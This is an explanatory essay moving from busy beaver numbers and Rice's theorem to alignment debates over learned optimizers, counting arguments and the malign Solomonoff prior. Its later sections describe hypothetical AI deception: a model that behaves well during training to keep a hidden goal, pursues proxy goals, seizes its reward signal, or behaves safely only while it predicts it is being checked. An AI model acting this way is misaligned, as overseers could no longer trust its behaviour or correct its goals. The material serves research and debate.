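The value of S(6) is still unknown, and the lower bounds are hard even to write down. In 10↑↑3, the arrows mean a tower of three tens, $10^{10^{10}}$, and 10↑↑8 is a tower of eight. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, a contributor called mxdys found the current champion in June 2025. It runs for more than

$$10\uparrow\uparrow(10\uparrow\uparrow(10\uparrow\uparrow 8))$$

steps. To picture this, take a tower of eight tens, build a new tower with that many tens in it, and then use the result as the height of a third tower. The record in 2010 was a number with 36,535 digits. "I keep on being surprised," the computer scientist William Gasarch told Quanta Magazine (2025).

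Machines designed by people have done badly here against machines found by search. In 1964, Milton Green used a clever recursive method for building machines to set the first six-state record, 436 steps. A reader commenting on Aaronson's *Life, blogging, and the Busy Beaver function go on* concludes that constructing a champion by hand "will never work".

mxdys's list of undecided six-state machines had 964 entries in early September 2026. By 30 October it was down to 608, counting equivalent machines once. The full enumeration has about 33 billion machines. BusyBeaverWiki's monthly newsletter *TMBR* (2026) attributes much of September's progress to AI solvers.

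Some of the remaining machines will be very hard to settle. One of them, Antihydra, in effect starts with the number 8 and repeatedly halves it, rounding down, and multiplies by three. This gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 39, 57, 84 and so on. Antihydra halts only if at some point it has produced more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. If odd and even numbers turn up like heads and tails in coin flips, the chance of this is less than one in $10^{224{,}000{,}000}$. So researchers expect Antihydra to run forever, but nobody can prove it. They are much less sure about another six-state machine, which has an estimated two in five chance of halting.

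Whether a larger machine halts can depend on the answer to a famous mathematical question. Blanchard and colleagues mention one with 744 states that halts only if the Riemann hypothesis is false, so Alpöge and Claude's proof of the hypothesis in November 2026 also showed that this machine never halts. Another, with 748 states, searches for a contradiction in ZF, a standard set of axioms for mathematics. If ZF is consistent, the machine runs forever, but ZF cannot prove that it does, by a theorem of Kurt Gödel's. In September 2026 a Twitter user who had been working with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reported a machine with only 256 states for which the usual axioms cannot settle whether it halts.

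### Rice's theorem

The logician Henry Gordon Rice published a general result about this in 1953. Rice's theorem covers properties that depend only on the outputs a program gives for its inputs, and not on features of its text such as length. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property.

The proof turns any such procedure into a halting predictor. Suppose a checker can tell whether any program will ever print the word "fire", and you want to know whether Antihydra halts. You write a program that runs Antihydra with its output switched off and then prints "fire". This program prints "fire" if and only if Antihydra halts, so the checker's result tells you whether Antihydra halts. The same method works for any program, so the checker would solve the halting problem. Turing had already shown that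 to be impossible, in effect by imagining a program that runs the predictor on its own code and then does the opposite of what was predicted.

The same construction works for other properties. If a program stuck in a loop lacks the property, the new program runs Antihydra silently and then behaves exactly like some program D that has the property. If Antihydra halts, the new program has the property. If Antihydra never halts, the new program behaves like one stuck in a loop and lacks the property, so the checker can tell the two cases apart. If a program stuck in a loop has the property, the same method works with a D that lacks it.

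If "dangerous" is a property of what a program does, then Rice's theorem rules out a checker that handles every program, always answers and is never wrong about which ones are dangerous. It's still possible to analyse particular programs, and some, such as `(print "Hello, world!")`, can be understood just by reading them.

People can also settle whether each program in a limited class halts. Blanchard and colleagues did this for the five-state machines. They first removed duplicates and machines that differ only in entries they never use, which left 181,385,789. They then ran these through a series of checkers, each of which could return "halts", "doesn't halt" or "unknown". Because a checker can return "unknown", it can be right every time it returns one of the other two results. Most of the checkers worked by finding a feature that the machine keeps forever and that rules out halting. (In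 chess, a bishop that starts on a white square will never land on a black one, and you can know this without following a single game.) None of the checkers could settle the last thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs.

Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to a single pass through a neural network, because the network does a fixed amount of arithmetic and stops. If the length of its input is limited, an engineer could in principle test every input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and inputs of 1,000 words, that would take about $10^{4{,}699}$ tests. The obstacle is the amount of computation, which a clever enough analysis might avoid, as it did for the five-state machines. An AI agent that can keep notes and run for as long as it likes is closer to the programs that Rice's theorem covers.

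Programmers can also avoid the theorem's limits by writing programs that are easy to check and refusing to run the others. This is harder with trained networks, because standard training selects for low loss, not for being easy to analyse.

### How well people have judged programs

Evidence of how well people judge the programs that engineers actually build comes from the historical record, not from theorems about Turing machines. That record contains large errors in both directions.

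The early errors were mostly optimistic. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of symbolic AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue did not beat Garry Kasparov until 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any human job within twenty years. Symbolic AI programs used explicit facts and rules that programmers wrote by hand, and the field's founders thought such programs could do much more than they did.

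The other half of the mistake was to underrate programs that nobody had written by hand. A book excerpt by Robert Wright in Fortune (2026) describes the old assumption, which Wright still held in 1983, that people would have to explicitly build the connection between words and meanings into a machine. Language models start training without anything like a dictionary and still end up handling language well. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in a 2018 lecture that such a system has plenty of linguistic knowledge, "but it wasn't put in by people". Husfeldt made the same mistake as late as 2015, when he had a low opinion of machine learning.

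Recent forecasts have mostly been too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, did worst, along with the general public. AI experts also expected too little. These are some of the misses:

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
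|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | 32% solved (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% solved (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long people take | 3 hours (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

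Todd's forecasts for the first two were more bullish than most. The biggest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium problems, until about 2054. Alpöge and Claude solved one of these, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. Todd had put the chance of this by the end of 2027 at 7%.

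Some well-known forecasts have instead overestimated the pace of AI progress. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks high-profile public predictions. Of the five it had resolved by August, only one had come true. The failures include Hinton's prediction that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021 and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario of very fast progress and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they predicted. They later raised this estimate to about 75%. Todd found company leaders only slightly too optimistic. Things they promised in six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

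The recent misses are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because many of them share a cause. AI progress sped up after 2024, and Todd admits to often guessing halfway between the old trend and the new one, which continued. Most of these forecasts were also about timing. A researcher who answered "2054" already believed that a program able to solve a famous problem exists and that people would find it. The researcher was wrong about how soon a search would succeed, which is better evidence about reachability than about existence.

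### Doubt in both directions

This record is a problem for anyone who feels sure about what program space contains, including people who feel sure it is full of danger. If intuition is too unreliable to show that dangerous programs are rare, it is also too unreliable to show that safe ones are. Yudkowsky's own rule is that a claim about a vast number of programs has a vast number of chances to be false. That applies to "every superhuman program would harm people" as much as to "every superhuman program would be kind".

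Gyges quotes a later claim that a mature AI's preferences are "practically impossible to predict, and vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". Both halves of this claim can be true. Nobody can predict next week's lottery numbers, yet any particular ticket will almost certainly lose. We know this because every combination is equally likely. Training does not give every program an equal chance, and nobody knows in detail which ones it makes more likely. The second half of the claim therefore needs evidence about training beyond the fact that the result is unpredictable.

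Not knowing which programs exist doesn't make safe and dangerous ones equally likely, either. Assuming equal odds gives different answers depending on how the programs are sorted. Someone who sorts them into safe and dangerous, and treats the two categories as equally likely, gets a one in two chance of a safe program. Someone who sorts the same programs into safe, dangerous by accident and dangerous on purpose, and treats all three as equally likely, gets one in three.

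On a strict definition, a program is safe only if it does no serious harm on any input, so one harmful input proves it dangerous, while a proof of safety has to cover every input. Similarly, running a Turing machine can prove that it halts but cannot prove that it runs forever. But safety can be hard to prove without being rare. Most five-state machines never halt, and the machine Antihydra almost certainly doesn't either, though no one can prove it.

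One can accept all of this and still urge caution, as Husfeldt did, because a mistake in one direction could do far more harm than a mistake in the other. Engineers don't open a bridge just because nobody has shown that it will fall. Caution is sensible under ignorance, but the case for it doesn't support the claim that disaster is likely. Anyone who makes that claim has to explain why training would lead to dangerous programs in particular, and the best-known argument is that a strong search tends to produce programs with goals of their own.

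## The view that a strong search produces programs with goals of their own

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave this argument its standard form. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches for weights that give a low loss. A chess program that looks ahead through possible moves is also an optimizer. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimizer, because its designer did all the searching.

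Training is therefore an optimizer, and the program it finds may be one too. For some tasks, a program that makes a plan for each new situation will score better than one that follows fixed rules, so training may find it. Hubinger and colleagues call such a program a mesa-optimizer, or learned optimizer. It must use some criterion to choose between plans, and this criterion is its goal. Engineers choose the training objective but not this goal. Training only scores the program's outputs on the training data, so it could produce any goal that leads to high scores there. After training, the program chooses its actions by its own goal, which may favor different actions than the training objective does in unfamiliar situations.

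Hubinger and colleagues compare this with human evolution, though they do not expect the analogy to hold up under close scrutiny. Natural selection favours organisms that pass on their genes. Plants do this through fixed responses, without planning. Humans make plans, but mostly for things like food, company and comfort, which used to go along with having descendants. Today people can pursue these goals skilfully and have no children.

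### When an inner search would pay

Training a program to play tic-tac-toe wouldn't favor a learned optimizer, because a few simple rules give perfect play. Chess has far too many positions for a few simple rules to do the same. The best chess systems of 2019 combined a trained network with a hand-written search routine. Hubinger and colleagues thought that a network without such a routine would plausibly have to learn something like one.

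They offer a simple model of why variety matters. Suppose that a program will face N situations and that each one requires a completely different way of acting. The model measures optimization in bits, and each bit halves the number of candidates, so 10 bits are enough to pick one candidate out of 1,024. Training has P bits to spend. It spends f(x) of them on building a program that can do x bits of searching itself, and spreads the rest evenly over the N situations. The program's own search goes entirely into the situation it is in. Training is then assumed to settle on

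$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left(\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x\right)$$

which is the value of x that gives each situation the most optimization in total.

For example, let P be 1,000 bits. Suppose that each bit of inner search costs 50 bits to build and that the network can manage at most 10 bits of it. Each situation then gets the following:

| | 10 situations | 100 situations |
|---|---|---|
| No inner search | 100 bits | 10 bits |
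| 10 bits of inner search | 50 + 10 = 60 bits | 5 + 10 = 15 bits |

With these numbers, an inner search pays once there are more than 50 situations.

The model's result depends mostly on the assumption that every situation requires a completely different way of acting. But a habit such as protecting the queen helps in a great many chess positions. If a few hundred habits cover most of what a program will meet, training can focus on those, and inner search no longer gains much of an advantage from a large number of situations. Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model rests on questionable simplifications and that N is hard to define.

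Pressure for compact solutions could also favour an inner search. Suppose training uses a single maze whose solution has 10,000 turns. A program that lists every turn is longer than one that tries each passage and backs out of dead ends, and the shorter program also solves other mazes. A training method that strongly favoured short programs might therefore find a general maze solver even though it used only one maze.

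Training must also be able to reach a learned optimizer. Gradient descent moves in small steps, so it needs a path to the program along which the loss keeps falling, at least roughly. Half of a search algorithm may not lower the loss at all, in which case training gets no useful feedback until many parts are in place. Larger networks make a path more likely, and so does memory for storing intermediate results. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues did not think that any existing system contained a dangerous learned optimizer, but researchers have since found networks that plan internally.

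### How the learned goal can go wrong

Suppose engineers train an agent to find its way through mazes and give it a reward of 1 for reaching a door. Every door in the training mazes happens to be red. An agent whose goal is to reach doors and an agent whose goal is to reach red things will behave identically and earn the same reward.

The engineers then put the agent in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors. It may get lost, an ordinary failure of skill. It may go to a blue door, as they intended. Or it may go straight past the doors to the nearest red object. In that case its skill at solving mazes has carried over, but it is not pursuing the engineers' objective.

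Hubinger and colleagues distinguish several kinds of mismatch, and variations on the maze can illustrate them:

- Proxy alignment: the agent's goal is something that went along with the training objective, such as reaching red things.
- Approximate alignment: the goal is close to the training objective, but the network represents it imperfectly. The agent might seek doors but count large windows as doors.
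- Suboptimality alignment: the agent has a different goal, and a mistake makes it behave well. An agent whose goal is to get outdoors might wrongly predict that every door leads outside. It would stop going to doors once it learned better.

Their own examples are mostly cleaning robots. One robot's goal is to get dust into its vacuum cleaner. It cleans floors well, but when it comes across a potted plant, it vacuums up the soil.

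More careful training data would help with the red doors, but the problem can remain even when the data show what is being rewarded. Suppose that pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and that the agent is rewarded for the light. The delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp, not the button. But an agent whose goal is to press the button will press it just as often as one whose goal is light. Training scores only what the agents do, so it doesn't favor one goal over the other.

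A program that pursues a proxy may even score better than one that pursues the real objective, because it needs less computation. A child who wants to avoid pain already has a reason not to stub its toe, while a child whose only goal was to spread its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe might slightly reduce its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Hubinger and colleagues add that many more goals match the training objective on the training data alone than match it everywhere. This is a counting argument and is open to the usual objections.

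Hubinger told the podcast AXRP that when two programs behave identically in training, the inductive bias of the training method determines which one it produces, and that this bias depends on how the programs work internally. The interviewer asked why engineers could not train on the situations that the program would meet in use. Hubinger replied that the world keeps changing, so some situations will always be new. Engineers can keep training a program after its release, but this corrects a mistake only after the program has made it. Hubinger worries about mistakes that are too serious to correct afterwards.

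### Behaving well for the time being

With enough varied training, a program will probably have to represent the training objective accurately. The objective could have become the program's goal. But a capable program could also represent it as a fact about its surroundings, just as a biologist can understand natural selection without adopting it as a goal.

Hubinger and colleagues give an example with a grid of nine squares. The engineers want the agent to go to corner A, but its goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. It will make five trips, the first two during training. If it goes to B on either of those two, training will change its goal to A. Suppose the agent knows this. If it goes to B on the first trip, it will reach B only once. If it goes to A on both training trips, it will keep its goal and can go to B on the other three. So the agent best serves its goal by doing what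 the engineers want until training ends.

They call this deceptive alignment, and say that it requires three things:

- The program's goal must extend beyond the next change to its weights.
- The program must be able to model the fact that training selects for some objective, and have some idea what that objective is.
- It must expect the threat of being changed to go away eventually.

A program that met these conditions would behave the same way in training whatever its goal was. Its good behaviour would therefore no longer be evidence of a good goal, and training would have little further effect on the goal.

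The grid example assumes all three conditions. Hubinger and colleagues explain in some detail how a program might learn about its training, since an AI that reads about the world will also read about AI. They say much less about why its goal would extend beyond the next update, and they consider it unclear when training would encourage this. Their most plausible case is a task that rewards planning across episodes.

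### Programs that cannot be trusted by watching them

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) raises a similar worry on more theoretical grounds. It considers agents that are part of the world they act in and face problems too hard to solve directly. Such an agent can search a rich space for something that works, and what it finds may itself be searching for solutions. This second search cannot just repeat the first, since that would save no effort, so its goal is likely to be an easier substitute for the original one. For example, a search for ways to make pizza may find a program whose goal is to knead dough.

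They then ask how much anyone can learn by testing such a program. Suppose you want a program that only ever prints 1, and a single 0 would be a catastrophe. You can't understand its code, so you can only run it and watch. Some programs of length L print 1 for a long time and then print 0. The longest such delay is a form of the busy beaver function, which grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. To be certain that an arbitrary program of length L is safe, you would have to watch it for that long.

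For a Turing machine that prints 1 at every step and 0 when it halts, the wait would be about 47 million steps with five states. With six, it would be longer than the tower of tens that mxdys found.

Demski and Garrabrant add that the average delay also outgrows any computable function, because the longest delay does so even after it is divided by the number of programs. Limiting the search to fast programs doesn't help either, because a slightly longer program can take far more time to print its 0.

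But one extreme case can make an average enormous. If only one program in a trillion waits more than a day before printing its first 0, a day of testing makes a randomly chosen program quite safe, however long the average delay. Testing would not give the same assurance about a program of the kind that Hubinger and colleagues describe, because it would print 1 for as long as it predicted that someone was checking.

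Demski and Garrabrant suggest that if searching a huge space causes the trouble, perhaps people should "solve problems by figuring things out" instead. They then ask how anyone could do that with a problem they don't yet know how to solve, except by trying things, and they leave the question open.

### Christiano's perfect search tool

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, considered what would happen if searching were easy. *Aligning a toy model of optimization* describes an imaginary tool called Opt, which takes a way of scoring strings of n bits and returns the string with the highest score. Opt needs only about n times the computation of scoring one string, whereas trying every string would take $2^n$ scorings. For strings of 100 bits, that is about 100 scorings instead of about $10^{30}$. Husfeldt's reason for not worrying would no longer hold, because Opt could find the monster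 in his library as soon as someone worked out how to score it.

Two uses of Opt would be enough to build a powerful AI. An engineer would collect data from many sensors, including a reward signal, and use Opt to find a program that predicts the data. The engineer would then use Opt to find a policy (a program that chooses actions) that earns a high reward when it interacts with the predictor. But taking control of the reward signal may be a good way to earn a high reward. Christiano asks whether someone could use Opt, with little overhead, to build an AI that is just as capable but uses its influence to help people. He doesn't know, and would also count a proof that this is impossible as progress.

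In the comments, a reader pointed out that any program Opt returns might contain an optimizer with a goal of its own. Christiano replied that engineers could also use Opt to search for failures. If they had a test for whether a program behaves badly on a given input, they could ask Opt to find an input on which the program fails the test. This would catch a program that misbehaves only when it receives a certain signal, because Opt's search would cover that signal too. The reader doubted that anyone could write such a test.

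Another commenter noted that Opt can check a finished policy but can't search for the policy with the best worst case, because that would mean using Opt inside the scoring function that Opt receives. Engineers could still refuse to run any policy that failed the check, so the worst outcome would be a system that does nothing. Opt's power would make it good at both finding dangerous programs and exposing them. Gradient descent is much weaker at both, but Christiano thought it might be easier to make safe because it works in many small steps and engineers can use the current program to help judge the next one.

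### Agents inside the Solomonoff prior

The Solomonoff prior is the set of weights that Solomonoff induction gives programs before it has seen any data. In 2016 Christiano argued that this prior may be "malign", meaning that some of the short programs that predict well contain agents who would use their influence over the predictions for their own ends. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) sets out the argument, which has these steps:

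1. The prior penalises programs for being long but not for being slow. A short program may therefore simulate an entire universe for billions of years.
2. Very simple rules can give rise to a rich universe, and intelligent beings would evolve in some of them.
3. Those beings could discover that their universe has simple laws, and conclude that what happens in it affects the predictions of anyone who uses the Solomonoff prior.
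4. Some of them would want to use this influence. They could arrange for their universe to output accurate predictions of someone else's data until that person faced an important decision, and then output a false one.
5. Their program could compete with the honest one. To predict what a camera will record, an honest program has to describe our universe and then pick out one camera in it, which takes a lot of bits. The simulated beings can work out for themselves which cameras are worth predicting.

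One candidate for a simple universe is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off depending on their neighbours. Xu guesses that about 16 bytes could describe its rules, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and a way of reading off an output. Allowing for error, he estimates that describing a universe with such beings would take 10 to 1,000 bytes. He estimates that the information that someone is using the Solomonoff prior to make an important decision takes at least a million bytes, so the beings would add little to the length of any program that fits the data.

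These figures are very rough. The rules of the Game of Life alone take anywhere from 6 to 96 bytes, depending on the programming language. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues more generally that the prior depends on the choice of universal machine, and that different machines lead to different predictions. Xu uses the lowest figure, reasoning that the beings would concentrate on people whose version of the prior favours them.

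Xu argues that an honest predictor need not be shorter than one that is honest for a while and then lies, because the lie needs no extra instructions. The lying program contains only the laws and starting conditions of a universe, and the beings in it come up with the lie themselves.

It is harder to see how these beings would deliver their message. In the discussion of *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, Michael Cohen argued that beings inside a program cannot observe which of their actions affect its output, and that no amount of intelligence can make up for this. Christiano replied that they don't need to know, because they could send their message in many ways at once, for example with giant structures or extremely energetic particles. Most of these attempts would have no effect on the output. But a rule for extracting data from a universe is very unlikely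 to pick out one ordinary camera, and Christiano thinks it is much more likely to pick out something conspicuous.

The blogger nostalgebraist raised a different problem in *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024). Beings in a computable universe could influence the Solomonoff prior, but no computer can calculate it, so they could not analyse it by simulating people who use it. They could simulate people using a practical approximation, but people with limited time would choose one that favours fast programs. A program that has to simulate a whole universe is extremely slow, so the beings could not influence that approximation.

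A commenter answered that manipulating a process often takes far fewer resources than running it. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess how officials decide whom to trust and exploit this without building a copy of the government. This seems right in general, but Nostalgebraist's worry about speed is harder to answer, because a practical method could give simulated universes almost no weight.

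Solomonoff induction has a guaranteed limit on its total expected error. In the comments on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), one reader relied on a similar limit for a version of the method that a computer could run. Another objected that the limit doesn't restrict when the errors happen. A completely wrong prediction adds only 1 to a total that may run into the hundreds, so the limit still allows a false prediction at the worst possible moment.

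Cole Wyeth, who wrote that post, had rejected the argument but came to take it more seriously because Solomonoff induction does not assume that it is running on a computer inside the world it predicts. Without that assumption, it is surprising that the data come from a robot and not from the inside of a star, and this needs explaining. A universe full of beings who simulate decision-makers would explain it. Wyeth compares this to the inference "I think, therefore God exists". He still guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign" in practice, because the other universe would have to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early, have enormous spare computing power, and contain beings who care about influencing worlds they can never visit.

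Some writers think the danger goes beyond Solomonoff induction. David Matolcsi's *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) treats the prior as inessential to the argument. In a review of Xu's post, Vanessa Kosoy argues that any powerful AI is at risk if it prefers simple explanations, looks for the best explanation of its own observations, and can reason about which universes would contain simulations. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) applies this to trained networks. If a network is uncertain where its data come from, it may give some probability to their coming from a simulation, and its predictions may then depend on what the simulators would do next.

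The networks in these later versions only have to reason about a universe, which takes far less computation than running one. But the danger then depends on the network accepting a long and speculative argument, and another commenter on Xu's post found it hard to imagine believing any such argument with more than 95% confidence.

### The objection from fixed computing power

The malign prior argument and the maze with 10,000 turns both rely on a preference for short programs. Ivan Vendrov's *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) objects that real training has no such preference, or only a weak one. Human programmers like short programs because they are easy to write and check, and the shortest solution to a problem is often a search. For example, bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it is in order, is probably the shortest sorting program, but it is extremely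 slow.

A neural network has a fixed amount of computation and memory. Vendrov gives the example of a network limited to 50 steps in a row, 100 million multiplications per step and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Gradient descent looks for the weights that give the best results within those limits, and a shorter program has no advantage. Searching uses some of the available computation. If checking one plan took a tenth of it, the network could compare at most ten plans, and would then have no computation left for coming up with good ones. A large collection of rules of thumb might do better. Hubinger and colleagues had similarly suggested in 2019 that a penalty on running time would discourage learned optimizers.

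Vendrov accepts that a network may well learn to search in some cases, such as randomly generated mazes, which have few patterns for rules of thumb to exploit. He also argues that evolution is a misleading comparison, because it had to fit the instructions for a brain into a limited amount of DNA, which favoured compact designs. Gradient descent sets every weight directly, so it has no such limit.

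John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied that Vendrov defines search too narrowly, as a process that evaluates many candidates and returns the best. Wentworth uses the word for any general method that takes in a problem and returns a plan for solving it. Good problem solvers spend most of their time on subproblems and analogies, and consider few complete solutions. Methods like these need much less computation than checking every option, and they work on many kinds of problem, so a network could have room for them. Vendrov agreed that people think this way but called it "not very search-like".

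The disagreement is partly about a word, but it matters to the case for danger. A thermostat compares the temperature with a target and acts on the difference, without considering alternatives. Vendrov accepts that training might produce more elaborate programs of this kind, and a program could pursue a harmful target competently without searching. However, Hubinger and colleagues use search to explain why a trained program would have a coherent goal, though they concede that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for one. If trained networks are mostly collections of rules of thumb, they need another reason to expect a goal that stays the same in new situations.

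Vendrov's budget also applies only to a single pass through the network. Language models now often write out thousands of words of reasoning before they answer, and each word takes another pass. A model can propose a plan, find a flaw in it and try another, using the text as its memory. Hubinger and colleagues listed this kind of memory among the things that favour learned optimizers. The objection is therefore much weaker for a model that writes out its reasoning than for a single pass.

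Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, defended the idea that training favours short descriptions. Gradient descent never measures the length of a program, but it starts from a random setting of the weights. Nesov argued that simple behaviours take up more of the space of settings than complicated ones, so training is more likely to find them. Vendrov replied with the example of a model made of a single square grid of numbers. Nearly every setting of the grid computes a function with no description shorter than the grid itself, so simple behaviours take up almost none of the space. A deep network may be quite different, and they did not settle which behaviours take up most of its space of settings.

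## The view that counting possible programs proves nothing about trained ones

A counting argument concludes that an outcome is likely because most possibilities are of that kind. Hubinger and colleagues used one when they noted that many more goals match the training objective on the training data than match it everywhere. Critics say this reasoning works for lottery tickets but not for neural networks, because training does not give every program an equal chance.

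### The comparison with creationism

Gyges compares the fear that training could find a dangerous program among all possible ones with the arguments of creationists like Dembski, who treat a working protein as if it had to come together all at once. Some put the odds of this at one in $10^{77}$ or one in $10^{150}$. Gyges writes that ignoring the steps in between is like saying that nobody can live a mile away because nobody has legs a mile long. Evolution alters what already exists. For example, the proteins that let people see red and green are about 96% alike, so evolution could make one by altering the other.

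Training also proceeds in steps. A network with random weights produces noise. Engineers then train it on data that mostly comes from people, and each new system tends to resemble the ones before it. Gyges thinks it would be hard to make anything intelligent without teaching it a lot about human values, because engineers would have to leave out all of language to avoid it. On this view, the programs that matter are the ones engineers can reach from those they already have. Engineers can study these without considering every possible program, just as a civil engineer can judge a bridge without considering every possible arrangement of steel and concrete.

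Gyges allows for exceptions, such as training on pure mathematics, an objective with no trace of human values. Gyges also accepts that careless developers could still cause a disaster, and rejects only the claim that disaster is nearly certain.

The comparison has a limit, however. Natural selection defeats the creationist's argument because it favours working proteins, the very outcome that was supposed to be too improbable. Training favours programs that score well, so it will reliably find safe ones only if safety goes along with a good score. In an example from the discussion of *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026), perhaps only a tiny share of the DNA sequences that would produce a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs. Evolution produced legs anyway, because they are useful. Nobody knows how hard it is to design a training process that favours leaving people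 alive the way evolution favoured legs.

### Counting functions

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope gave the objection a mathematical form in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), an essay for the blog AI Optimists. Their main target was an argument that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out in *Scheming AIs* (2023). It concludes that training will probably produce a schemer, an AI that performs well in training as a way to gain power later, because many different goals would give an AI a reason to scheme, while few would make it perform well for other reasons. Belrose and Pope reply that, by the same reasoning, neural networks would never generalise, or do well on examples that were not in the training data.

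Suppose a program takes seven yes-or-no inputs and gives a yes-or-no answer. There are $2^7$, or 128, possible cases, and so $2^{128}$ possible functions. The correct rule is to answer yes when at least four of the inputs are yes, and engineers train a network on 64 of the cases. A function that gets all of these right can give either answer on each of the other 64, so $2^{64}$ functions, or about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$, fit the training data.

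Only one of those functions is right on every case. The average one gets 32 of the remaining 64 cases right, no better than chance. About one in 26,000 gets 48 or more right, and about one in 220 billion gets 58 or more. If training picked one of these functions at random, networks could not learn from examples how to handle new cases.

Trained networks do far better than that. Belrose and Pope give the example of adding two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible answers to each, so the number of possible functions from problems to answers has about 430 million digits. Fixing the answers to 992 training problems shortens that number by only about 4,300 digits, yet networks trained on 992 problems learn to solve new ones.

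Networks can represent programs that fit the training data but fail on new examples, so an inability to represent them cannot be why trained networks generalise. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues that shows this. The researchers changed the loss so that it rewarded networks for doing badly on a separate set of examples. These networks got nearly all of the training data right but scored below 53% on new examples, where guessing would give 50%. A normally trained network scored 98.5%. The bad networks were usually quite close to the good ones in the space of weights. An altered training process can therefore find bad programs that ordinary training does not.

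Counting functions also gives the wrong prediction about network size. Belrose and Pope report that wider networks usually generalise better than narrow ones and, with suitable training settings, never worse. Counting implies that larger networks should generalise worse, because they can represent more functions and nearly all of those functions are bad.

### Counting programs instead

Hubinger answered in the comments that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. He would count programs instead, and a huge number of programs can compute the same function. For instance, a short program still computes the same function after someone adds notes that the computer ignores.

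This changes the result of the seven-input example. Suppose every program is a string of exactly 1,000 bits and the computer ignores whatever comes after the instructions. If the correct rule takes 100 bits, the other 900 can be anything, so $2^{900}$ programs compute it. A program could instead look up each answer in a table, using 100 bits of instructions and 128 bits for the table. The training data fix half of the table, which leaves 64 table entries and 772 unused bits free. That gives $2^{836}$ lookup programs, which together cover all $2^{64}$ functions that fit the data. Programs that use the correct rule outnumber them by about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ to one.

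Counting programs therefore predicts that networks can learn, at least when the correct rule is short. (With these numbers, the tables would outnumber the programs that use the rule if the rule took more than 164 bits.) The counting argument also becomes an argument about simplicity, since twice as many programs compute a rule that is one bit shorter. Solomonoff induction also gives more weight to simpler rules by design.

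The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes applies this version to goals, arguing that more programs have an arbitrary goal than a helpful one. A list that starts "the goal is aardvark, the goal is abacus" is much longer than a list with only "the goal is helpfulness". He also makes the point in terms of simplicity. "The goal is" is shorter than "the goal is helpfulness", and a program that stopped there could take its goal from whatever bits happened to come next.

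For this to work, the program must already be able to plan and deceive. If it can, almost any goal gives it a reason to do well in training, so the training data cannot rule the goal out. Byrnes accepts that counting is evidence against a network having these abilities. But people who worry about powerful AI are asking what happens once a network has them.

Zack Davis rated the essay 9 in a review, then lowered his rating to 1 after reading Byrnes's comment. He still wondered what the counting added to the argument. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, but the guess that it lands heads about 60% of the time is very likely right. When some possibilities are much more probable than others, we can conclude little from how many there are without knowing those probabilities.

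Belrose objected that neural networks are nothing like programs with comments. A network is arithmetic with a fixed size and running time, so it doesn't come in longer and shorter versions that could be compared. Hubinger agreed that it would be best to count settings of the weights, but said that nobody understands the space of settings well enough to do so. Alex Turner, whose *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024) also attacks the counting argument, took basically the same position. Both sides therefore agree that counting functions is a mistake, and that nobody can yet do the relevant count, which is over weight settings.

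The two sides disagree about whether anyone had made the mistake of counting functions. A commenter on Turner's essay points out that the people best known for counting arguments do not endorse counting functions, but grants that they may have changed their reasoning afterwards. Critics had some reason to read Hubinger this way, because in a talk he had compared the number of models of each kind and put the number of perfectly aligned ones at essentially one. Turner objected that this makes no sense as a count of weight settings, since many settings compute the same function. Hubinger replied that he had been simplifying for an audience.

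### What a rough count is worth

Carlsmith argues that scheming deserves substantial weight because many goals would lead to it and he sees no strong reason to think that training avoids them. This is a weaker claim than saying that training will probably produce a schemer just because schemers outnumber non-schemers among possible models. He puts the chance of scheming at about 25% for a somewhat better-than-human model that pursues goals coherently and understands its own training. Belrose and Pope suggest 0.1%, but their figure is for future AI systems in general, so the two are not directly comparable.

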